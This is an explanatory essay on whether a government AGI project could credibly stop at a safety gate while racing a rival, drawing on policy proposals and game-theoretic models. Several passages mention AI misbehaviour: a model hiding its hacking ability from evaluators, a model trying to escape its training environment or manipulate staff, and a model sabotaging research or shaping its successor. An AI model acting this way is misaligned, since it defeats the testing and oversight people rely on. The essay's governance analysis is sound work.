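# Whether a state AGI project could credibly halt at a safety gate during a race with rivals

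## State AGI projects, safety gates and what "credible" means

A state AGI project is a program under direct government control that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The United States has no such project. As of late 2026, companies still build the most capable American systems, and the federal government mostly partners with them and asks them for voluntary commitments. But proposals for a state project have circulated in Washington since 2024, and the more cautious ones include safety gates. A safety gate is a check that the project sets in advance and must pass before it trains, scales or deploys a more capable system.

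A safety gate works only if a project that fails the check stops. A government that launched the project to beat a rival (China, in most American proposals) would have to stop while the rival kept working. It might refuse, or it might stop and find that the rival thinks the announcement is a trick.

### Who has proposed one

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of relations with China, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which puts orders first in line at suppliers. A critic in Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked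 and unanswered* thought the recommendation looked like an insertion because its phrasing did not match the rest of the report. Much of the money would have gone to companies, so it is unclear whether the Commission intended direct government control.

Two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo from the Washington think tank to the incoming president, proposed a more military design. It called for several "moonshot" programs in parallel, arguing that AGI is not purely a matter of hardware and that the country could afford more than one attempt. One program would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general and the president's AI czar. The memo also counted at least two national programs in China that openly aimed to reach AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute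 for General Artificial Intelligence, and none in the United States. However, the Chinese model it singled out for its performance came from a startup, DeepSeek. The memo's recommendations cover funding, export controls, espionage and options for destroying hostile AGI systems, but include no check that one system must pass before work on the next begins.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the fullest design with gates. It takes no position on whether the US government should centralize AGI development, but examines how to limit the damage if it does. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials and compel companies to accept defense contracts. By monopolizing computing power, the government could in effect ban the largest training runs elsewhere without formally nationalizing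 a company, although lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. One argument for government involvement is a RAND Corporation finding, cited in the paper, that companies may be unable to protect their models from theft by well-resourced states without government help.

Critics have attacked the project itself. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" that races to advanced AI and then establishes American control over AI development worldwide. They take this scenario from earlier accounts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards extinction as a likely result of the current course. They rate the project's risk of misuse as low, because few people would have access, but rate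 the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and losing control of the AI as high. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons, which is common in this debate. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy, and that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

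The government has instead set up a program to use AI for science, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It calls for a platform on which the Department of Energy can train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Companies supply much of the AI. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic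 and Google were among those contributing $2.4 billion of tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium. The order has rules on classification, vetting and cybersecurity, but nothing that works as a safety gate.

Other moves in 2026 gave the government some influence over the companies, but well short of control. In June Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in AI companies, an idea Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for days earlier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). On September 29 six companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices. Days later Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its first stated purpose is to ensure that America continues to lead, according to the announcement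 in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Some people have called for outright public ownership, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, but by the end of the year no agency had a mandate to build AGI itself. Any claim about how an American state project would behave at a safety gate is therefore a forecast that has to rely on cases from elsewhere.

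### How a safety gate works

Suppose a state project has trained a model and wants to train a successor with four times the computing power. The rules require a test of whether the current model hides its abilities from evaluators. The evaluators find that it does, because it scores badly on a test of hacking skill but shows that skill when it seems not to detect a test. The gate "fires", meaning that the project has failed the check and may not start training the successor. The engineers may proceed only if a board of technical experts accepts their safety case.

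A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Other dangerous industries already work this way. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which expects evidence that a reactor design would have a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to proceed. Under a strict rule, a project therefore fails at the gate if the evidence shows danger or if nobody can yet produce good evidence either way.

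Hastings-Woodhouse would put checkpoints before and after a model's main training, before any use of the model inside the project, and whenever it would later gain new access to data, computers or other systems. At each checkpoint, the board would have to approve by a supermajority. Congress would give the board its powers by law. Such a gate is stricter than a reporting rule, which requires staff to tell their leaders about a new capability but lets work continue. AI companies already tie tests to growth in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As of 2025, by Hastings-Woodhouse's account, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Companies have also promised in principle to stop at certain thresholds, but have often left those thresholds vague.

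A halt, or pause, is a stop to capability advances that the government orders because a gate has fired. Halts would probably not be rare in a project that kept to its own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse holds that the project should insist on affirmative proof of safety, and also that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A government could avoid halting by accepting weaker evidence, and one in a hurry would have strong reason to do so.

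### Two questions in one word

A halt is credible in the full sense if it meets two conditions. The government must have reason to stop when its gate requires it, even if stopping would by then set it back, and the rival must have reason to believe that it has stopped.

The first question would arise even if every official were sincere. When a government writes its gate, it gives up nothing and gains goodwill from worried scientists and allies. If the check fails years later, the project may by then be a few months ahead of the rival, the test result may be ambiguous, and the officials who must decide may not be the ones who made the rule. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that fear of being overtaken could lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe when testing is inconclusive. The supermajority vote is meant to counter that pressure.

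Companies have faced the same problem, and at least one made an exception for it in writing. Anthropic's policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Hastings-Woodhouse sees an advantage in a single government project, which could set one standard without worrying about competition between companies. That is true within one country, but the project would still have a competitor abroad, and the government could write the same exception into its own rules or lower its safeguards without one.

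The second question is what evidence a rival would have that the project had halted. Data centers look much the same from outside whether they are training a new model or running an old one, and a state project would classify most of its work. The rival would have to rely on intelligence, what it can observe and whatever the halting government chooses to reveal. It could doubt a real halt or believe in a false one, so a halt can be credible in one sense but not in the other.

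| | The rival has reason to believe the halt | The rival has no reason to believe the halt |
|---|---|---|
| **The government has reason to stop** | Credible halt. The project stops, and the rival can take that into account in its own plans. | Real but invisible halt. The project stops, while the rival suspects a secret site and races on against a competitor that is standing still. |
| **The government has no reason to stop** | Successful deception. The rival sees idle machines at the known site and relaxes, while training continues elsewhere. | Empty promise. The gate exists on paper, and neither side changes its behavior because of it. |

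The top right cell deserves more worry than it usually gets. A government could give up a great deal to honor its gate and reduce only the danger from its own program, not the danger from its rival's. Being believed helps the halting government only if the rival has its own reason to prefer a slower race. A rival that is sure the leader has stopped might slow down too, or it might see a chance to get ahead and speed up.

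Three terms from the study of bargaining between states help here. A commitment is a step that makes backing out later difficult or damaging. One attempt at this would be to give the safety board its powers by statute, so that a president who wanted to overrule it would need Congress or a court fight. A costly signal is an act that shows intent because a state without that intent would lose too much by doing it. For example, opening a data center to foreign inspectors would harm a government that was secretly training there much more than one that had stopped. Audience costs are the political penalties a leader faces for backing out of a public commitment. They bear on both questions because they give the leader a motive to keep the promise, and a foreign government can see that motive. However, voters cannot punish anyone for ignoring a gate that is kept secret.

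### Three kinds of halt

How much weight each question carries depends on what the other side is doing.

The hardest case is a halt while the rival keeps racing. The government that stops loses ground every month and cannot count on anything in return, so the main issue is whether it will stop at all. A safety gate leads to this case by default, because it belongs to one country's project and is triggered by evidence about that country's model. The rival's system may have the same flaw, but the rival has not necessarily looked for it.

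Both sides may instead announce a halt without checks, each relying on its own intelligence services and the other's word to know whether the other has stopped. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did roughly this with nuclear tests between 1958 and 1961. Each government's reason to stay stopped then depends on its belief that the other has stopped, so even a false rumor of breakout (a secret advance by a party that has agreed to stop) can end the arrangement.

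In the third situation both sides halt with checks. The two governments agree on mutual monitoring, so that each can confirm the other has stopped. Barnett and Scher want a global version of this, a moratorium on frontier AI that they call a "Halt" and think might last decades. They would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments monitor and restrict dangerous AI work when they decide to. Hastings-Woodhouse, who starts from a national project rather than a treaty, sees a similar need and proposes that the project run its own program to develop verification technology, including controls inside AI chips. Such checks remove much of the guesswork about the rival, which makes it easier for each government to obey its own gate. If a gate triggers a halt before the two governments have agreed on monitoring and tested it, the halt begins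 in one of the first two situations, and they must negotiate any checks while still competing.

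## What a halt stops, what keeps running and how it ends

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a protocol under which any technician on the project could start a halt. A technician who suspected, for example, that a model was trying to break out of its training environment would tell a point of contact, the only intermediary, who would then stop the training run. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever held it would avoid all interaction with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

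Keeping the run stopped takes more senior approval. Within about an hour, the technician has to justify the stop to the teams responsible for compliance and risk monitoring. If they find the threat credible, they pass it on to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. The board has the final say on whether to extend the halt or resume training. The technician's power to stop the run is similar to one Toyota gives its factory workers, who can each pull a cord to stop the production line.

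A spy could abuse this power to slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a stop, but a dangerous model might not leave time for a review. Requiring senior approval to extend a stop beyond the first hour limits the damage one employee could do.

The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis with a state alarmed by American progress. For security, the data center would have no connection to outside networks, so there could be no remote switch, and the order would go through the same point of contact.

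One person can begin a halt, but restarting requires a safety case and a supermajority of the board, as at any other checkpoint. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the president would nominate the board's members and the Senate would confirm them, so a determined president would still have some influence. If the board thinks the danger is real and will last, the government should tell China that it has stopped, ideally sharing evidence of the dangerous capability, and seek a non-proliferation treaty. The board would have no part in that diplomacy.

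Company policies offer a state project little to copy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on their commitments to put development on hold until their safeguards are adequate. None scored above 50 percent, and eight scored 25 percent or less. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at critical thresholds, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. That gap matters because a model that has failed a gate may still be running. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of operating a model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause in training removes only the second danger.

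### How much has to stop

A government would also have to decide how much else to stop. It could combine the options below, which run from mildest to most severe.

| What stops | What the halting state gives up | What it could keep doing quietly |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The model in training, for as long as the halt lasts | Train a similar model on the same chips |
| All large training runs | Any model much stronger than the one it has | Generate data for later training and test new methods in small runs |
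| Use of the newest model for AI research | The extra research speed that the model provides | Carry on under another name, such as testing |
| All capability research | New methods as well as new models | Let researchers develop ideas on paper or on a few hidden chips |
| Chip purchases | Computing power for the restart | Let private companies buy the chips and requisition them later |

A stop to all large training runs needs a definition of "large". *AI breakout time*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, lists several possible thresholds, including the current frontier, a dangerous capability, and a cap on the computing power used in any one run. A cap is the simplest to state, but Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models developers can train below it.

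*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a stricter version for companies. Developers would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They could still stockpile training data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A state project might serve mainly other government agencies, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model was helping an agency or producing training data.

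Limits on using the newest model for AI research matter more as AI does more of that research. The think tank IFP proposes shifting resources toward deployment or safety work once automated research crosses set thresholds. The AI Futures Project suggests a simpler rule that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. This would delay when a model could sabotage the research or shape its successor to serve its own goals, but it could be a serious disadvantage in a race. The group estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, so the rule would leave American researchers with weaker models than their Chinese counterparts.

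Capability research as a whole is harder to police. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that work on algorithms does not depend on expensive, conspicuous infrastructure the way large-scale computing does. He thinks one country could become fairly confident that another was not building new data centers, but much less confident that it had no secret research effort.

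The scope of a halt therefore affects the two conditions for credibility in opposite ways. A government can easily agree to stop one training run, but the rival has little reason to care because the project can still advance by other routes. A freeze on research and chip purchases would matter much more to the rival, but it would set the government back so far that it would have a stronger motive to refuse or to cheat.

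### What builds up during a halt

Chip purchases during a halt determine how fast the project can move afterward. Gan models a developer whose computing power doubles every six months, whether or not it is training anything. After a year's halt, it has four times as much. It can then follow its original research path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it goes back to using half, its research runs twice as fast as when the halt began.

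Gan's equations imply that a 12-month stop at the start of an 18-month climb to expert-level AI would delay the finish by only about five months if the government's stock of chips kept growing. If the government also froze that stock for the year, and growth then resumed where it had left off, the delay would be the full 12 months. These figures are illustrative, since they rest on assumed rates of growth and returns to research.

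Better algorithms would add to the effect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after a year the same chips could do the work of nearly three times as many. With a fourfold increase in chips as well, the project would have the equivalent of about 11 times its original computing power. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, so 11 is probably too high. Even so, the first model after the restart could be a much bigger step than the one the gate had blocked, and therefore harder to test. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder", but it worries about this more under international agreements, which could last for years, than in a pause by one country.

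A rival that saw new chips arriving at a supposedly idle project could reasonably suspect that it was preparing to advance rapidly. Weapons laboratories set a precedent by continuing to work during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61. Promising a mutual halt would not remove the problem, because growing computing power lets a cheat reach the frozen frontier sooner, as Gan shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

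### Safety research during a halt

A government could answer such suspicions by switching almost everything off, but it might then waste the time the halt gave it. Carlsmith sees the main purpose of a halt as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so AI systems would have to do much of this research, which would take capable models and a lot of computing power to run them.

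In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at half its usual rate during a pause if all computing power serves customers, and at a little over twice the usual rate if the share freed from capability research goes to safety research. These figures are rough. Nobody has measured the rates, and the gap between them depends on how useful extra computing power turns out to be for safety work.

Carlsmith says Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would accept a near-total shutdown because they have little hope for alignment research at current levels of human ability. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, far longer than one country could wait while a rival kept going.

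If a halt exempted safety research, the strongest model available to do that research would be the one that had just failed the gate. If the model failed because it hides its abilities, the project could not safely trust its work. The exemption would also let the project pass off capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate them.

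The group proposes that companies reserve perhaps 5 percent of their computing power for safety research at first, and later 25 percent, and publish the results and most of the code, so that any company using this share to improve its models would also help its competitors. A state project could hardly accept the same rule, because its main competitor is the rival state. It could instead limit safety research to a fixed share of its chips and to models that existed when the gate fired. Researchers would still have capable models to work with, but the rival would need some way to check both limits.

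### Ways to end a halt

Existing treaties give little guidance on when a halt should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. Finke also compares ways to end an international limit on AI, several of which could apply to a halt by one government.

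A fixed end date is the easiest rule to check, and it keeps the halt from becoming indefinite unless the government renews it. But the danger may be no smaller when the date arrives. Developers who expect no renewal can use the last months to prepare for a fast restart, and opponents of the halt know when to lobby. In a one-sided halt, the rival would also know how long it had to catch up.

Requiring the project to pass a safety test before restarting ties the restart to the reason for the halt, but the project could game the test. The AI Futures Project warns that developers might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, although it thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further and reviewing the developer's research. Staff might also patch the behavior that triggered the halt without removing its cause. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that such patches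 can reinforce deception.

A test can mislead even when it is run honestly. Finke describes one in which attackers spent 3,000 hours on a system without getting harmful output on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so on all ten within five days.

A test that nobody can pass would make the halt indefinite. Some advocates want something close to formal proof of safety before a restart, but Carlsmith objects that waiting has its own risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which safe advanced AI might reduce. Using a simple model, Carlsmith estimates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Under this standard, a halt could end before the risk reached zero, but officials would have to estimate small changes in a risk that experts cannot agree on.

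The government could instead restart when the rival gets too close. The AI Futures Project expects that the United States would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This option might make a halt easier for a president to order. But it would also give anyone who wanted to restart an incentive to overstate the rival's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping the people who track China separate from those building AGI, and notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. The rival would have a reason to hide its progress so that the halt continued.

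An open-ended review has no fixed target that a project could game, but it gives great power to whoever conducts it and could last the longest. Barnett and Scher would begin their moratorium with a short pause of months to years, and would lift the moratorium only when the field has "justified confidence" that it can proceed without catastrophe. Carlsmith doubts that even an international halt could last for decades, partly because new political leaders might pull out.

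Finke recommends an international limit that would run for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Any country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest frontier data center so far took to build.

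Five years would be too long for a one-sided halt if, as the AI Futures Project estimates, China would need only about a year to catch up. A government could still halt for a few months, during which the board would write the restart test and then vote on whether to renew the halt. The government would also do better to state in advance what kind of Chinese advance would end the halt. Otherwise, it would probably still restart if it thought it was about to lose, but China couldn't know what would trigger the restart.

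## When stopping serves a government that fears losing the race

Many people who want AI development to slow down agree with their opponents that slowing down alone is too risky. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way to pace AI development. The signatories acknowledged that competition kept any single company from slowing down. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), extended this reasoning to countries, which would risk strategic as well as commercial defeat. If this reasoning always held for governments, a state AGI project would override its safety gate whenever the gate required it to halt alone.

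### The prisoner's dilemma and its assumptions

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An AI race has this form if each government would most like to race while its rival stops, then prefers a joint halt to a joint race, and would least like to stop while its rival races. A government with these preferences should never halt.

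Gan gives this ranking payoffs of 3.2 for racing alone, 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for a joint race and 0.6 for pausing alone. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which they share equally unless only one of them races. Gan also assumes that racing costs more than pausing, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. These values are only meant to illustrate the ranking, and different values can change it. By the same formula, if the chance of catastrophe in a joint race were above about 53 percent, a government would do better to stay paused while its rival raced.

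Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, set out when the dilemma arises. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if

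(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 1, B is 0.3 and x is 0.1, the left side is 0.28, so the dilemma holds only while the shared loss is below 0.28. Above that, the race becomes a coordination game in which each country does best by matching the other, so joint caution is stable once both have adopted it.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates that if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent. If catastrophe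 is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent.

But none of this helps a government that would be stopping alone. In the RAND model, using the numbers above, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 0.65 − c by accelerating and 0.37 − c by holding back. The size of c doesn't affect the choice, because Abraham and colleagues subtract all of it as soon as either country accelerates. Similarly, in the LessWrong post's basic model, pausing lets the rival win, and the rival's AI is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. (The post adds that pausing alone could be worthwhile at high risk if the loser's AI could cause one too.) In both models, a country that holds back lowers its chance of winning and gets no extra safety. By contrast, a halt at a safety gate would be temporary, so the project might still arrive first, and its purpose would be to make the project's own system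 safer.

### A model of a temporary halt

A small model can include both features. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let a safe win by the government's own project be worth 1, a safe win by the rival v, and a catastrophe 0. The project arrives first with probability w. Its system then causes a catastrophe with probability p, and the rival's system, if the rival arrives first, does so with probability r. Going on is worth

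w(1 − p) + (1 − w)(1 − r)v.

A project that is well ahead but has just failed its gate might have w = 0.9, p = 0.4, r = 0.4 and v = 0.3. Going on is then worth 0.54 + 0.018 = 0.558. If a halt would cut the project's own risk to 0.1 but give the rival time to gain ground, halting is better as long as the project's chance of arriving first stays above 0.525. The government could therefore give up more than a third of its chance of winning and still do better by halting, even if the rival races throughout.

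The table shows how this break-even chance changes with the government's view of its rival.

| Value of a rival's safe win (v) | Rival's risk r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.525 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 (almost as good as winning) | Halt always pays | 0.15 | 0.525 |

A government that dreads its rival's victory needs better odds of arriving first before it will halt, but not dramatically better. Suppose it thought a rival's win was worse than a catastrophe (v = −0.5), and going on carried a 40 percent risk of catastrophe (r = 0.4). Halting would still be the better choice as long as its chance of arriving first stayed above 0.675, because so high a risk makes going on a poor way to win. The rival's carelessness matters mostly to a government that could accept a careful rival's victory.

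How much safety the halt adds has a larger effect. If the halt cut the project's risk only from 0.4 to 0.3, the break-even chance would rise from 0.525 to about 0.73. A government that expects to spend the halt waiting for a safety method nobody has found therefore has much less reason to stop than one with a specific repair to make. How much a halt lowers the chance of arriving first depends on how many months the lead provides.

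The model leaves out any danger from whichever system arrives second, which can be large in Gan's simulations. With both countries racing at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's program, for instance by some defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a joint pause of 24 months rises from 7 percent to 79 percent. Gan also finds that some rules for slowing down, such as a ceiling on monthly risk, can lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because they let the rival catch up when both systems are at their most capable.

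### Why a leader has more reason to stop

A country that is far ahead can lose some of its advantage and still probably win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. In its model, winning after racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and winning after pausing carries none, but pausing lowers a country's odds of beating a rival that races.

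A leader that would win 90 percent of the time if both countries did the same thing would win about 67 percent of the time if it paused alone, given fairly low uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Under Roussel and colleagues' equations, a leader that puts no value on a rival's win should still pause if it counts a catastrophe as a loss of at least 0.97, where a safe win is worth 1. The loss would have to be almost 9 for either of two evenly matched countries to pause alone, and almost 17 for the laggard in the first case. On the scale of the worked example, these losses correspond to v of 0.49, 0.90 and 0.94.

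Roussel and colleagues call the situation in which the leader pauses and the laggard races "Subversion". A state project would face this if it stopped at its safety gate and its rival carried on. More uncertainty about the technology would make pausing easier to choose, because sprinting would then help the laggard less. For the same gap in capability, doubling the uncertainty lowers the leader's threshold from 0.97 to about 0.58. But the model is tilted toward pausing because it assumes that a pause removes all the risk, and it also treats the race as a single decision.

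The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two competing companies that can change speed at any time. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leader's capability exceeds the level that this knowledge makes safe. In one equilibrium, the follower always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up.

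The leader in this model is purely selfish, yet it can halt while its rival races. When the danger is low, both sides race in equilibrium. At intermediate danger, either racing or pausing can be an equilibrium, and at high danger only the pattern with pauses is. Faster safety progress favors pausing, as in the worked example, where the halt had to improve safety enough to be worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the danger depends only on the more capable system, so a follower adds no risk until it catches up with the leader. A government that thought its rival reckless would not accept that assumption.

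A halt could also lead the rival to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) studies companies that cannot restart once they have stopped. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, a company can stop first and count on its rival to follow, and the race never goes past a certain level of technology in any equilibrium. If the news arrives late, each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. If each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race until disaster. A secret state project is closer to these last two cases.

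### How information about the rival changes the choice

All these calculations depend on what a government knows about its position. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that better information can make a race more dangerous. In its model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

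If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5 and full enmity (1), it accepts a 50% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it chooses complete safety.

For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 2, the equations give no risk of disaster when neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is 33 percent when each knows only its own and 42 percent when both know everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, even strong teams neglect safety if the race is close. More information can instead reduce the risk when enmity is low and capability matters little.

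Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, using a measure called decisiveness, which is how reliably a small performance advantage leads to victory. Greater decisiveness usually means more danger, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. The paper also finds that public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness is high but safer when it is lower, since countries that discover they are far apart in the race compete less. If the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, each side invests less in safety because its own caution protects it less.

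Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 accurately showed that the space race was close, and the United States sped up in that race too. A president told that China is close behind would feel the same pressure to ignore a safety gate, whether or not the estimate was right.

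The laggard's behavior also matters because it determines r. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology before catching up. A leader facing such a rival could halt with less fear of a reckless shortcut. But these models assume that players weigh risks consistently, and people may not. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in which pairs of people raced for a prize. Unsafe moves were faster but raised the chance that the winner would lose everything. Raising the maximum chance of loss from 60 to 90 percent did not clearly change how people played. Exploratory analysis linked later unsafe moves to the opponent's last move, the player's position in the race and the player's own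 first move.

### Rereading the evidence at the gate

A government may sincerely plan to halt and then talk itself out of it. In the worked example, if halting lowered the chance of arriving first from 0.9 to 0.65, it would be worth 0.648, and continuing would be worth the same if the project's own risk were 0.3. An official who puts that risk at 0.4 should therefore halt, but one persuaded that it is 0.29 should continue.

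Experts could easily disagree by that much. By then, officials can count the months a halt would take and see which rival would use them, while the danger is still a disputed probability. The estimate of the risk could fall without anyone lying. Engineers could argue that the test was unrealistic, or run it again with a better prompt. Managers could decide that extra monitoring makes up for the failure, or that the threshold was too cautious given what people now know about such systems. Any of these arguments might be correct, but a project in a hurry will look much harder for reasons to lower its estimate than for reasons to raise it.

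The temptation also grows as the goal gets closer. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round. While arrival is unlikely, countries care more about the returns they earn along the way, which may favor caution. As it becomes likely, the prize for arriving first matters most. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar change in the Manhattan Project, arguing that safety lost ground to speed as the path to a bomb became clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the path was much clearer. The project later went ahead with the first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The decision was not simply reckless, because the scientists had calculated that this was improbable, but they made those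 calculations while trying to finish the bomb.

One reply is that failing a gate fixed in advance is evidence that a model is dangerous. The people who set the threshold did not know which model would fail it or how close the rival would be, so they had less reason to bias their judgment. Suppose officials think beforehand that a model is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that a flawed model has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 25 percent. If 80 percent of flawed models and 20 percent of sound ones fail the test, a model that fails has an 80 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk rises to 40 percent. Officials who would accept a 25 percent risk but not a 40 percent one should then halt.

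If a review after the failure would excuse nine models in ten, whether sound or flawed, officials learn nothing from its approval, and the risk is still 0.4. The rival's progress is a new argument only if it is faster than the gate's designers expected, because they knew there would be a race. New evidence about the model itself should count if the reviewers would have accepted equally strong evidence pointing the other way.

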